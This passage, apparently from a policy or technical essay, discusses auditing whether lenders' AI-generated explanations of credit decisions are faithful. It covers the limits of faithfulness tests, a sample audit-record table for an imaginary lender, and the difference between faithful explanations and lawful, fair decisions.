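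- It can choose among many results of one method. On a set of German credit records, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- It can choose the data with which the method compares the applicant. In a toy example with two groups of people, comparing someone with their own group instead of everybody moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.
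- It can choose the model. Two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions for a diabetes dataset could have different explanations even where they agreed.

Bordt and colleagues argue that outsiders can't object to any of these choices because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. They add that testing the explanations doesn't help, because an examiner who can query the model to test an explanation could use those queries to check directly for discrimination, which makes the company's explanation redundant.

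Measuring faithfulness helps auditors hold a company to its explanations. An auditor can test a claim such as "The model needed the word 'Woman'" on a model that handles masked words properly. If four explanation methods rank the words differently, the auditor can compare how well each one supports a stated claim, so the company can no longer defend all four by saying that there is no right answer.

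But a faithfulness test can't ensure that the company gives the most useful explanation when several are true. Each of the 100 counterfactual explanations describes a change that really would reverse the decision. A bank could always choose one about income and never one about the applicant's age, and every explanation would pass. The remedy is a rule about which explanations to give, such as Regulation B's ban on leaving out a principal reason, together with a selection method that the bank must commit to before it sees the cases. The test also can't reveal a poor choice of model, since the explanations would be true of whichever model the bank chose.

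Explanations are redundant in the search for discrimination, where an examiner should test the decisions instead. But a written reason is still useful to the person who receives it. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of late payments, she knows what to challenge, and a regulator can penalise the bank if that statement is false.

Bordt and colleagues also say that the examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. An erasure test by an independent auditor is one such test. Masked fine-tuning therefore makes their advice easier to follow, although the auditor still has to check that the company built the hook honestly.

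Someone has to run the tests, because experts can't reliably judge an explanation by reading it. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students explanations of image classifiers, each with a score for how faithful it was, and asked whether they would recommend the model. When participants knew the subject, as the doctors did with chest X-rays, their answers depended on whether the explanation matched what they knew. Participants without that knowledge tended to follow the faithfulness score, though not all of those results were statistically significant.

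The study was small and its models were imaginary, but it suggests that an experienced loan officer would be bad at checking a bank's notices, because "late payments" looks like a plausible reason whether or not the model used them.

### What an audit record should contain

If the company and the applicant later disagree, they will need to know exactly what the auditor tested. None of the rules above prescribes a record of this, but the ways in which audits fail suggest what it should include. The examples here are for an imaginary lender:

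| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A commitment to the weights, the approval threshold, the explanation software, and evidence that this version makes the real decisions | Version 4.2, in use since 1 March, with a threshold of 25% |
| Specification | The claim, the altered inputs, how to judge each response and how to combine the results | "Correcting the named factors together would have led to approval"; the share of notices for which this is true |
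| Justification | Why this claim suits the purpose, written before the test | Applicants use the notice to find errors and to qualify next time |
| Masking checks | Whether the model handles the altered inputs properly | No impossible combinations of late accounts; results of MaSF and the blank-input check if the test uses masks |
| Scores | Results with intervals, including separate samples for groups at risk | 291 of 300 notices passed, or 97%, with a 95% interval from 94.4% to 98.4% |
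| Failures | Every notice that failed, the likely cause and what the lender did | Nine failed, six because two factors acted together; the lender sent nine corrected notices |
| Events requiring a new audit | Changes after which the results no longer apply | Retraining, a new threshold, new data sources, new explanation software or a different mix of applicants |

The auditor should write down the specification and its justification before seeing any results. The auditor should also record the results of any other tests run later, because a notice that passes one test and fails another may contain a claim the lender didn't intend.

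The threshold belongs in the record because changing it can make a notice false even if the model stays the same. Suppose an applicant's probability of default would fall to 22% if her utilization were corrected. If the lender tells her that this correction would be enough for approval, the notice is true when the threshold is 25%, but false after the lender lowers the threshold to 20%.

The list of failures matters most for accountability. A regulator can see from a pass rate of 97% that the system mostly works, but that rate doesn't help the nine people who received wrong reasons. They need corrected notices, and perhaps a new decision if the mistake stopped them from challenging the first one.

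### A faithful explanation of an unfair decision

Passing this audit would show that the lender gave its true reasons, but not that those reasons are acceptable. If a model lowers an applicant's score because she is a woman and the notice gives that as a reason, the notice is faithful but the decision is unlawful. A lender can also refuse an applicant lawfully but give a false explanation, which breaches its duty to give reasons.

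A faithful explanation can also rest on bad data. If a credit bureau puts someone else's late payments in the applicant's file, "late payments" correctly describes why the model refused her. The mistake is in the file, and the notice serves its purpose if it leads her to check the file.

The difference between a faithful explanation and a fair decision has become more important since the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. Suppose a model relies on length of residence, which disadvantages a protected group whose members move more often. The lender could truthfully cite "length of residence" in every notice and would no longer be liable under Regulation B for the effect alone. The notices could still help an applicant show that the lender applied the factor differently to her, or support a claim under another law that covers such effects.

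Even accurate individual notices can't show how large the disadvantage is. A regulator has to measure it by comparing approval rates across groups, and then decide whether the lender has a good enough reason for using the factor. Similarly, an audit can establish that the rejected job applicant was denied an interview because of "Woman", but a court has to decide what the company owes her for it.
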